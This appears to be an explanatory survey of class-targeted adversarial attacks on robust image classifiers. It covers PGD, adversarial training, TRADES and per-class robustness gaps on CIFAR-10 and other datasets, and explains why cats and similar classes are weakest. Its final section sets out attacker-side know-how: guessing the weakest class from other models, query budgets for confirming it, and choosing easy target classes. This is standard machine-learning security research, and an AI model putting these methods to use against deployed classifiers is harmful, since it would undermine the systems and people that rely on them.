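# Attacks on the weakest classes of adversarially trained classifiers

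## What is a class-targeted attack on a robust model?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong class even when a person sees no difference. Some training methods make classifiers harder to fool this way, but they protect some classes less than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used one of the most common of these methods to train a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with equal numbers of each class. On unaltered test pictures, the network recognised 93% of the automobiles and 65% of the cats. When the researchers altered every picture to try to cause an error, it still recognised 67% of the automobiles but only 17% of the cats.

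In a class-targeted attack, the attacker chooses the true class of the inputs to alter. Papers on robust classifiers usually report the average error rate under attack over all classes, which was 56.4% for this network. An attacker who wants any error can do better by altering only pictures of cats, because the network misclassifies about 83% of them once they are altered.

The cat class is also weak in networks other than the one from 2021. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench and found cat the weakest class in 76% of them. It used a certified score (a proven lower bound on the change needed to flip a prediction) and did not attack the models. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) uses attacks and names cat and deer as the most vulnerable classes.

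### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines this formally for a picture x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. A second picture z is an adversarial example if the classifier's top-scoring class for z is not c, z lies within a distance ε of x, and every pixel value in z is in the valid range.

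The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. It stands in for the requirement that a person should still see a cat, which nobody knows how to define exactly. Its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Under the ℓ2 norm, distance is the overall length of the change, and the attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Robustness figures under the two norms are not comparable.

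To search for adversarial examples, an attacker needs a loss function L(θ, x, y): a number that is high when the network with parameters θ gives little probability to the correct class y of picture x. Ordinary training lowers the loss by changing θ. Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises it by changing x, as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss.
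3. Move every pixel value a small fixed step α in its direction.
4. Wherever a pixel value has now moved more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection onto the set S of allowed pictures around x:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

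Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8 levels. Seven steps could move a pixel by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same picture and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. This led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

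That was somewhat optimistic, because PGD with a fixed step size and the usual loss can miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to address this. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size with FAB, another gradient-based attack, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and sends the model 5,000 queries. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack brought accuracy under attack below the published figure for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

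### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches within the budget for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of pictures, then updates the parameters using the altered pictures and their true labels. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean pictures with ordinary training, so adversarial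 training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

The expectation in the formula averages the loss over all pictures, so two networks with the same total loss do equally well on this objective, even if one's losses fall mostly on cats and the other's are spread over ten classes.

TRADES is the other widely used form of adversarial training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the objective into a term for getting clean pictures right and a penalty for predictions that change under attack:

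$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{K}\left(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\right)\right]$$

Here K measures how far the network's predicted probabilities for the altered picture x′ differ from those for the clean picture x, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ and mostly set it to 1 or 6. When they raised β from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. The true label y appears only in the first term. If the network already classifies a clean picture of a cat as a dog, the penalty encourages it to keep predicting "dog" under attack, which makes the prediction more stable but doesn't help the cat class.

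### Robustness one class at a time

The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The test set has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 per class. Some papers refer to classes by number, counting from either 0 or 1, so "class 3" in one paper and "class 4" in another can both be the cat.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and robust error is the remainder. For a single class c, robust accuracy is

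$$A_c = \Pr\left[f(x+\delta) = c \;\text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \;\middle|\; y = c\right]$$

Nobody can check every possible δ, so researchers run an attack on the 1,000 test images of the class and count the images on which it fails. This count is an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack might succeed on some of those images. Because the CIFAR-10 classes are equal in size, the model's overall robust accuracy is the mean of the ten class robust accuracies.

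A weak class is one whose robust accuracy is below the model's overall robust accuracy. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) define a "vulnerable class" the same way in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. In a network they trained by Mądry's method, which had an overall robust accuracy of 52.1% under PGD, four of the ten classes (bird, cat, deer and dog) were weak. The worst-class robust accuracy is the lowest figure for any class, here 25.3%, for cats. Researchers have since begun to optimise this figure as well as report it. For example, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) selects the saved version of a model with the highest mean of average and worst-class robustness.

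Robust error mixes two things, since a classifier gets some cats wrong with no attacker present. Zhang and colleagues therefore split it:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error R_bdy is the share that the model gets right when clean but wrong under attack. These are the inputs that lie on the correct side of the model's decision boundary but within ε of it, so that an allowed change can carry them across. The same split works within one class. (Xu and colleagues use it that way, but their formula for the boundary term leaves out the condition that the clean input be correct, and read literally it would count some pictures twice.)

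Applied to the network from the start of this section, the split is instructive. The figures come from Xu and colleagues' table of errors, with the boundary error obtained by subtraction:

| Class | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 34.8% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Automobile | 6.1% | 28.2% | 34.3% |

Natural error accounts for 28.7 points of the 48-point gap in robust error, because the network misclassifies many cats even without an attack. The attack also succeeds more often on cats. Among the images that the network classifies correctly when clean, PGD finds an adversarial example for about 73% of the cats, compared with 30% of the automobiles.

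### Source class and target class

The word "targeted" has an older meaning in this field, and it gets in the way. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer counts as a success, so the attacker just raises the loss on the true class. In a targeted attack the attacker fixes the wrong answer in advance, say "truck", and pushes the score for "truck" above the score for the true class. Both terms concern the answer that comes out. A class-targeted attack concerns the picture that goes in. The true class of that picture is the source class, and the wrong class into which the attack pushes it is the target class. An attacker can fix either, both or neither:

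| | Any wrong answer counts | One fixed wrong answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Pictures of every class** | Untargeted attack: any picture, any error | Targeted attack: any picture, read as "truck" |
| **Pictures of a chosen class** | Class-targeted attack: a cat, read as anything else | Class-targeted attack with a fixed target: a cat, read as "dog" |

Choosing a weak source class makes an attack more likely to succeed, but fixing the target class makes it less likely, because fewer outcomes count as success. Tian and colleagues ran an untargeted variant of PGD against a TRADES model on the 1,000 cat pictures in the test set. The model misclassified 738 of them, including 254 as "dog". An attack aimed at "dog" could turn more than 254 of the pictures into "dog", but it could not succeed on more pictures than the best untargeted attack.

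Even careful papers blur these distinctions. AutoAttack uses targeted losses internally, trying nine wrong classes in turn, but its purpose is untargeted because any error counts against the model. A defender may also use the weak class as the target during training, hoping to make that class more robust. This is a targeted attack in which the weak class is the label the attack aims for, rather than the true class of the input.

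The simplest class-targeted attack runs ordinary PGD only on images from one class, such as cats. Its success rate is the robust error of that class, which any per-class evaluation already includes.

### The threat model

In this threat model, the attacker chooses the source class but has the same perturbation budget ε as in a standard test and does not tamper with the training data. The choice of class is the attacker's only extra freedom, and it requires control over inputs of that class. An attacker who wants a particular stop sign misread, for example, cannot choose the class.

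An attacker can have three levels of access to the model. With full access (a white-box attack), the attacker knows the parameters and can compute gradients, which PGD requires. With query access, the attacker can only submit images and observe the output. With no access, the attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against it, and relies on some of them also fooling the real model. These transfer attacks are weaker than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD with full access, 64.2% when the adversarial examples came from an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy without adversarial training.

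Less access to the model reduces the advantage of choosing the class but does not remove it. Tian and colleagues attacked the same adversarially trained network with full access, with queries, and by transfer from an ordinarily trained substitute. Cat was the weakest class and automobile the strongest each time. The gap between them was 46 points with full access or queries and 19 points with transfer. An attacker with little access also has the separate problem of working out which class is weak.

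Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave the first clear statement of this threat for adversarially trained models in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. They warned that average robustness may give a false sense of security because "the attacker can focus on attacking the vulnerable class", and that this is especially dangerous when that class is a critical one, such as "human" in autonomous driving. A few months earlier, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) had argued more generally in *Fairness Through Robustness* that "it may be easier for an attacker to target a particular subgroup", where a subgroup could be a class or a group of people defined by race or gender. Under their criterion, which also covers class-targeted attacks, a model is fair if an attacker has no incentive, at any given budget, to perturb members of one group over another.

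The driving example applies only if the class is weak and errors on it matter. Benz and colleagues showed that cats are a weak class. Their benchmarks contained digits and everyday photographs, and they did not test a driving system. Xu and colleagues raised a similar worry about a traffic-sign recogniser that performs well overall but is easy to fool on a few specific signs. Their example is also hypothetical, and it does not include an attacker who chooses the sign.

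## How unequal is robustness across classes, and why?

In 2020 and 2021, three research groups measured large differences in robustness between classes. The causes are less settled.

### The first measurements

Xu and colleagues had trained their robust CIFAR-10 network by Mądry's method with a budget of 8/255, and they compared it with a second ResNet18 trained only on clean pictures. They counted both networks' errors class by class, attacking with 20-step PGD. Against the ordinarily trained network, PGD succeeded on every picture of every class. The remaining figures were:

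| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% |
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
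| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% |

(The paper isn't quite consistent. Its text gives 82.4% for cats and an average robust error of 56.4%, while these ten rows average 55.3%.)

Birds, cats, deer and dogs are the weak classes here, and all four vehicles are more robust than average. A class's difficulty for an ordinary network only roughly predicts its robustness. Dogs were much harder to recognise than deer before adversarial training, yet the attack succeeds more often on deer.

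Xu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes hard classes harder. Clean error did rise by more percentage points for cats (23.5) than for automobiles (4.3), but it grew by a similar factor in both classes, 3.1 for cats and 3.4 for automobiles. Part of the wider gap in clean accuracy may therefore come simply from errors growing by a similar factor in every class.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in the other settings they tried. A larger network, WRN28, had a robust error of 77.2% on cats and 29.3% on automobiles. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, robust error was 73.7% for the digit 8 and 38.8% for the digit 1. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave similar gaps, as did randomised smoothing, a defence with provable guarantees.

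Tian and colleagues repeated the measurement on six datasets. They recorded the distance between the best and the worst class, for clean accuracy after ordinary training and for robust accuracy after adversarial training:

| Dataset | Contents | Clean-accuracy gap, ordinary training | Robust-accuracy gap, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.0 points | 6.0 points |
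| SVHN | House numbers | 5.5 points | 37.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 10.8 points | 52.8 points |
| STL-10 | Larger photographs, 10 classes | 36.1 points | 51.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 30.0 points | 44.0 points |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 68.0 points | 78.0 points |

On every dataset, the gap between the best and worst class is wider for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, but how much wider varies greatly. On CIFAR-10 the robust gap is about five times the clean gap. On ImageNet an ordinary network already had a gap of 68 points, so adversarial training can hardly be the main cause of the 78-point robust gap.

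The rows also aren't comparable. Tian and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST (with pixel values from 0 to 1), 0.031 on the middle four datasets and 0.007 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they plotted 12 randomly chosen classes. If the table uses the same sample, as the modest CIFAR-100 figures suggest, the gaps over all classes are wider than those shown.

### Has the gap shrunk?

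Papers from 2025 report new figures for the same methods, which researchers retrained as baselines for new defences. In the table below, the 2021 rows come from Xu and colleagues. The single-run 2025 rows come from *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, and the last row, an average over five training runs, comes from *TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025). Every row is for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, trained without any attempt to help weak classes.

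| Year | Training | Attack | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Mądry's method | PGD | 43.6% | 17.3% | 26.3 points |
| 2021 | TRADES | PGD | 50.7% | 22.4% | 28.3 points |
| 2025 | Mądry's method | PGD | 49.3% | 21.0% | 28.3 points |
| 2025 | TRADES | PGD | 51.8% | 30.4% | 21.4 points |
| 2025 | Mądry's method | AutoAttack | 46.4% | 16.8% | 29.6 points |
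| 2025 | TRADES | AutoAttack | 48.2% | 25.9% | 22.3 points |
| 2025, five runs | TRADES | AutoAttack | 49.7% | 23.1% | 26.6 points |

Mądry's method shows no sign of improvement. The TRADES figures look better in two of the 2025 rows, but much of that is probably due to the choice of which saved version of a network to test.

The soft-label paper's rule for that choice counts worst-class robustness, which overstates the weakest class's robustness. Medi and colleagues instead averaged over the last five passes through the training data. Their shortfall of 26.6 points is close to the 2021 figures. Their worst-class figure varied more between runs (±0.8 points) than their average did (±0.2).

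Average robustness can improve without any improvement in the weakest class. RSLAD trains a small network on the predictions of a larger robust one. In the soft-label paper's AutoAttack tests, its average robust accuracy was 51.3%, about three points above TRADES, but its worst-class robust accuracy was 25.5%, slightly below TRADES.

On harder datasets, the weakest class has almost no protection. Medi and colleagues measured a worst-class robust accuracy of 1.5% for TRADES on CIFAR-100, compared with an average of 25.6%. On STL-10, the worst class had 7.6% and the average was 29.9%.

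### Do ordinary networks have the gap too?

The measurements by Xu and colleagues and by Benz and colleagues agree more closely than their descriptions do. Xu and colleagues wrote that ordinarily trained networks show no such disparity between classes, while Benz and colleagues wrote that they do, and that adversarial training widens it.

Ordinarily trained networks have weak classes even on clean images. Xu and colleagues reported error rates from 1.8% for automobiles to 11.3% for cats, a sixfold difference that they treated as negligible compared with the differences after adversarial training. In Benz and colleagues' ResNet56, the weakest class was about 9 percentage points below the average clean accuracy after ordinary training and about 30 points below it after adversarial training.

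An ordinary network attacked with a budget of 8/255 has a robust error of 100% on every class, so no gap between classes can appear. The classes look equal only because the attack is so strong. Under FGSM, a weaker attack that takes a single gradient step, the soft-label paper's ordinary ResNet-18 still classified 18.6% of pictures correctly on average and 9.0% in its weakest class. This accuracy isn't real robustness, but it shows that some classes were easier to fool than others.

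Adversarial training made even cats, a weak class, harder to attack, lowering their robust error from 100% to 82.7%. It hurt them only relative to automobiles, which gained much more robustness, and in clean accuracy, where cats lost much more than automobiles did.

### How minimising the average creates a weak class

Adversarial training lowered the average clean accuracy of Xu and colleagues' network by about ten points. To test whether the wider gap between classes was merely a by-product of this loss, they analysed a simple problem in which adversarial training widens the gap but barely changes average accuracy.

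The problem has two equally common classes. Each is a normal distribution in d dimensions with equal spread in every direction, and the centres are at (η, …, η) and (−η, …, −η). The standard deviation of the positive class is K times that of the negative class, where K > 1. The linear classifier computes w·x + b and predicts the positive class if the result is above zero.

All the coordinates are alike, so the best classifier weights them equally, and the only thing left to choose is b, which sets where the boundary lies between the two clouds. Writing σ for the standard deviation of the compact class, the value that minimises average clean error is

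$$b_{\text{nat}} = g(\eta) = \frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta - K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2} + \frac{2\log K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}$$

Even with this boundary, the spread-out class has the higher clean error. That is the sense in which it is the harder class.

Suppose now that an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε. When the weights are equal, the best attack shifts every coordinate by the full ε towards the other class. Minimising robust error is therefore the same problem as before with both centres moved ε closer to zero, and the solution is b_rob = g(η − ε). Xu and colleagues proved that g increases with η, so b_rob is smaller than b_nat. This moves the boundary towards the harder class, which raises that class's clean error and lowers the easier class's.

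Their two-dimensional example puts the centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), with variances of 2 and 1 and ε = 0.5. Only the sum x₁ + x₂ matters to the classifier. For the spread-out class, this sum has mean 4 and standard deviation 2; for the compact class it has mean −4 and standard deviation 1.41. An attack can shift the sum by 1. The formula gives b_nat = 0.564 and b_rob = 0.353, and the normal distribution gives the errors:

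| | Ordinary boundary (x₁ + x₂ = −0.56) | Robust boundary (x₁ + x₂ = −0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, spread-out class | 1.12% | 1.48% |
| Clean error, compact class | 0.76% | 0.50% |
| Robust error, spread-out class | 3.74% | 4.68% |
| Robust error, compact class | 4.25% | 3.06% |
| Average robust error | 3.99% | 3.87% |

With the ordinary boundary, the spread-out class is the more robust of the two. Moving the boundary raises its robust error by 0.94 points and lowers the compact class's by 1.19 points. Average robust error falls by about an eighth of a point, and the spread-out class becomes the weaker one.

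The boundary moves because the densities of the two classes fall off at different rates. When the attack pushes the classes towards each other, the density at the old boundary rises about 4.3 times for the compact class and about 2.8 times for the spread-out class. Moving the boundary slightly towards the spread-out class then corrects more errors than it introduces. Average clean error hardly changes (0.94% before, 0.99% after), so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the wider gap between the classes in this example.

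The example shows that the effect can happen, but not how much of the gap in real networks it explains. The difference in robust error here is 1.6 points, compared with 48 points between cats and automobiles. The model also relies on one class being more spread out, and doesn't explain why that class should be cats. Xu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they fit a small neural network to the same kind of points, so the effect doesn't depend on the boundary being a straight line.

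The linear model also predicts that the easier class gains clean accuracy, whereas in the real network all ten classes lost some. Xu and colleagues addressed this in an appendix by adding many coordinates whose class means are smaller than ε. These non-robust features help classify clean inputs, but an attacker can reverse them. A robust classifier has to ignore them, so both classes lose clean accuracy, and the harder class loses more.

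Benz and colleagues built one dataset with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, and trained a ResNet18 on each. The differences between classes were similar in both networks. This suggests that losing non-robust features probably isn't what makes particular classes weak, though it may explain why every class gets worse.

### Similar classes

Benz and colleagues proposed instead that a class is weak because other classes look like it. They had found that changing the architecture, the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule hardly altered which classes did badly, which suggested that the cause lay in the data.

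The evidence is a confusion matrix, a table that shows how many pictures of each true class the network assigns to each possible class. For CIFAR-10 the matrix is close to symmetric, so a network that often mistakes cats for dogs also often mistakes dogs for cats. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five related classes each, and most of the errors fell within a superclass. For example, the network often confused classes of people with one another but almost never mistook a person for a reptile.

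Tian and colleagues found the same near-symmetry in adversarially trained networks under attack, on all six datasets. On SVHN, the attack often made the networks misclassify 6 as 8 and 8 as 6. On STL-10, it almost never made them misclassify a dog as a truck. Their attack made a TRADES model misclassify 738 cat pictures, 641 as other animals and 97 as vehicles.

A confusion matrix only shows that similarity and vulnerability go together. Tian and colleagues also ran two experiments that changed the similarity itself:

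- **Removing a class.** They counted 200 cat pictures that an attack turned into dogs, then retrained the network without any dogs. Under attack, the new network classified 119 of the 200 correctly as cats. The attack didn't simply find another wrong class for them.
- **Changing backgrounds.** They gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, so that some digits shared a colour. Under attack, the network confused the digits that shared a background, even where their shapes were quite different. Its errors on clean pictures followed the backgrounds much less.

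The background result may apply to photographs too. When Tian and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of all 1,000 cat test pictures with plain white, robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The original backgrounds therefore seem to account for some of the cat class's low robustness.

A class's weakness seems to depend on how many neighbours it has. One close neighbour is not enough to make a class weak, since automobiles and trucks resemble each other and both are among the more robust classes. Confusion between cats and dogs doesn't explain why cats are weaker than dogs either, because it causes about the same number of errors in each class. But in the TRADES test, cats were also misclassified as frogs (139 pictures), deer (113) and birds (82).

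A class can be weak just because of its position among the others, without any trade-off in training. Suppose three equally common classes lie in a row, with equal spread and neighbouring centres four standard deviations apart. Points in the middle class can be misclassified on either side, so its clean error is 4.6%, compared with 2.3% for each outer class. If an attacker can move every point by one standard deviation, the errors rise to 31.7% and 15.9%. The gap grows from about 2 percentage points to about 16, even though the best boundaries stay the same.

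The two explanations are compatible, and both could apply to CIFAR-10, but they have different implications for a defender. If training reduces the weak class's robustness to improve the average, a different objective could recover some of that robustness. If the class is weak because it resembles too many others, reweighting the objective can only move errors from one class to the classes most similar to it.

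### Larger training budgets

One way to look for a sacrifice in real networks is to train against stronger attacks and see whether the weak classes get worse. In 2022 Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, did this with Mądry's method at training budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. They trained a ResNet18, a ResNet50 and a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 and tested them with FGSM, PGD and C&W, another gradient-based attack, at budgets of 16 and 20/255. Their measure of inequality is the variance of robust accuracy across the L classes:

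$$V = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{c=1}^{L}\left(A_c - \bar{A}\right)^2$$

where Ā is the average of the class robust accuracies A_c. For the ResNet50 under FGSM at 16/255, they reported:

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 0.012 |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% | 0.024 |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% | 0.032 |
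| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% | 0.039 |

When the training budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy rose by 12 points on average and by 28 points for ships, but fell by 4 points for cats. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that adversarial training trades one class against another, because accuracy on cats fell in absolute terms, not only relative to other classes. Ma and colleagues gave no error bars, but with 1,000 test images per class, sampling error gives the drop for cats a standard error of about 1.3 points. The drop is therefore probably real, although variation between training runs could add to the uncertainty.

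The variance across classes rose with the training budget for all three networks and all three attacks. Ma and colleagues saw the same trend with TRADES and on CIFAR-100. Much of this trend is weaker evidence than the cat figures. A ResNet18 trained at 4/255 and attacked by PGD at 16/255 had an average robust accuracy of only 3.5%. When every class is close to zero, the variance has to be small, which is also why an ordinary network shows no robustness gap. At a training budget of 16/255 the average was 22.5%, so the classes could differ more.

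Whether a larger training budget makes robustness less equal depends partly on the measure, because dividing the standard deviation by the average changes the result in some cases. This relative spread rose from 0.39 to 0.48 for the ResNet50 under FGSM but fell from 0.89 to 0.50 for the ResNet18 under PGD. An attacker who picks the weakest class cares about that class's own robust accuracy. The published class figures that show this accuracy falling come from one network under a single-step attack.

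Ma and colleagues also offered a proof, using a version of the two-cloud model, that the variance always rises with the training budget, up to the budget used in the test. The worked example above is an exception. With a test budget of 0.5, the spread-out class starts out more robust, so the gap closes as the training budget rises from zero to about 0.12, then grows again as the spread-out class becomes the less robust one. The theorem is a reasonable guide for larger budgets, where the harder class is already the weaker one.

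## How does an attacker find the weakest class and exploit it?

Networks trained on the same data tend to be weak on the same classes, so an attacker can often guess a model's weakest class without access to the model. An attacker who can query the model can test the guess. The attacker then needs only ordinary methods to attack that class. How weak a class looks depends a good deal on the attack used to measure it.

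### Guessing from other models

Benz and colleagues measured how closely models agree about their weak classes. For each model, they took the amount by which each class's accuracy lies above or below the model's average. They compared two such lists, u and v, by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{\sum_c u_c v_c}{\sqrt{\sum_c u_c^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c v_c^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the same pattern of strong and weak classes, and 0 means no relation. Since each list averages zero, this is the ordinary correlation coefficient. (The paper is vague about whether it compares deviations or raw accuracies. But one of its MNIST values is 0.64, which raw accuracies close to 100% could not produce.)

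Five ImageNet networks with different architectures, all adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, had pairwise similarities above 0.92. The similarities were slightly lower for ordinarily trained networks, above 0.88 on ImageNet and above 0.83 on CIFAR-100.

The 0.92 figure seems to describe accuracy on clean images, but an attacker is more interested in accuracy under attack. Tian and colleagues published per-class robust accuracies for four CIFAR-10 defences, and the same calculation on their PGD results gives between 0.96 and 0.98 for all six pairs of defences.

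If the accuracies of two models on 1,000 classes have a correlation of 0.92, and the spread of accuracy across classes is the same in both models, a class 40 points below average in the attacker's own model should be, on average, about 37 points below average in the target. The two models may still have different weakest classes.

On CIFAR-10, the agreement extends to the weakest class itself. Tian and colleagues attacked networks trained by Mądry's method, TRADES, MART (which gives extra weight to misclassified examples) and HE (hypersphere embedding, explained below). Each cell gives the robust accuracy of cats, followed by the next weakest class:

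| Attack | Mądry's method | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 41.5% (dog 49.4%) | 41.9% (bird 49.7%) | 45.7% (deer 50.1%) | 42.2% (bird 52.0%) |
| C&W | 37.7% (dog 41.0%) | 38.5% (bird 39.0%) | 39.5% (deer, dog 41.0%) | 44.4% (bird 47.1%) |
| PGD | 25.3% (deer 36.7%) | 29.4% (bird 37.8%) | 35.4% (deer 37.7%) | 34.5% (bird 41.0%) |
| Transfer | 68.3% (dog 69.2%) | 68.0% (dog 70.0%) | 66.7% (dog 68.8%) | 60.8% (bird 75.6%) |
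| Query-based | 31.4% (deer 42.7%) | 44.4% (bird 46.4%) | 49.0% (deer 54.1%) | 44.7% (bird 52.7%) |

Cat is the weakest class in all 20 tests, and automobile is the most robust in all 20. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the tests cover only four networks, all with the same architecture. In seven of the tests, the margin between cat and the next class is under 2.5 points, which sampling error could reverse. The C&W and query-based tests used only 200 pictures per class, so the half-point margin for TRADES under C&W amounts to a single picture. The second-weakest class is bird, deer or dog, depending on the defence and the attack.

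Cat is not always the weakest CIFAR-10 class. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, averaged results over several robust CIFAR-10 networks and found that deer had the fewest correct classifications under 20-step PGD. In Shah and colleagues' certified scores, cat came last in all but four CIFAR-10 models, and dog came last in those four.

Agreement may also be weaker outside ordinary photographs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) attacked models that compare images of the same place taken at different times and label what has changed. The most vulnerable classes varied across datasets and models. According to the paper, a low attack success rate means little for a class that is rare or that the model hardly recognises in clean images.

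An attacker who mistakes another weak class for the weakest still succeeds more often than one who doesn't target a class. Against the network trained by Mądry's method, PGD succeeds on 74.7% of cat pictures and 63.3% of deer pictures, compared with 47.9% of all pictures.

### Measuring with queries

An attacker with query access can attack n pictures of each class and count how often the attack fails. If two classes have true robust accuracies A₁ and A₂, the measured difference between them has a standard error of

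$$\sqrt{\frac{A_1(1-A_1) + A_2(1-A_2)}{n}}$$

In the network trained by Mądry's method, the two weakest classes under PGD are cat at 25.3% and deer at 36.7%. For the 11.4-point difference to equal two standard errors, the attacker needs

$$n = \frac{4\,(0.253 \times 0.747 + 0.367 \times 0.633)}{0.114^2} \approx 130$$

pictures per class. With a sample of this size, deer would look weaker than cat only about 2% of the time, and cat would come out as the weakest of all ten classes about 96% of the time. Separating cat from automobile takes just eight pictures per class, so a sensible attacker would drop the strong classes early.

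The attacker also has to pay for the queries. At Square Attack's 5,000 queries per picture, 1,300 pictures could take 6.5 million queries.

Clean errors take far fewer queries to measure, at one per picture. The network that Xu and colleagues trained misclassified 34.8% of clean cats and 26.9% of clean dogs. By the same formula, telling those two rates apart takes about 270 pictures per class, or 2,700 queries in all. Ranking the classes by clean error would have correctly identified cats as the weakest class, but it would have put dogs and deer in the wrong order.

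Natural corruptions such as frost and blur are a less reliable substitute for an attack. Benz and colleagues found that cat was the weakest class under adversarial perturbation, but dog was weakest under most natural corruptions.

When two weak classes are nearly tied, an attacker needs a very large sample to tell which is weaker. In the MART network, the accuracies for cat and deer under PGD are only 2.3 points apart, and separating them by two standard errors takes about 3,500 pictures per class. The attacker has little reason to collect that many, because choosing deer by mistake would lower the attack's success rate by only 2.3 points.

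### The easiest wrong answer

An attacker who needs a particular error can use a confusion matrix computed on attacked pictures, where each row shows how the model classified the pictures of one true class. In Tian and colleagues' TRADES test, the model classified 254 of the attacked cats as "dog" but only 14 as "ship", so "dog" is the obvious target for an attacker who starts from a cat.

The attacker can also choose the target class separately for each picture. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes a query-based attack that starts untargeted, then switches to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class is leading. Untargeted attacks can waste queries by drifting from one wrong class to another, and committing to one avoids this. Switching at any point between 5 and 500 iterations made no significant difference, because the leading wrong class usually settles within the first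 few iterations. Targeting a randomly chosen wrong class worked very badly.

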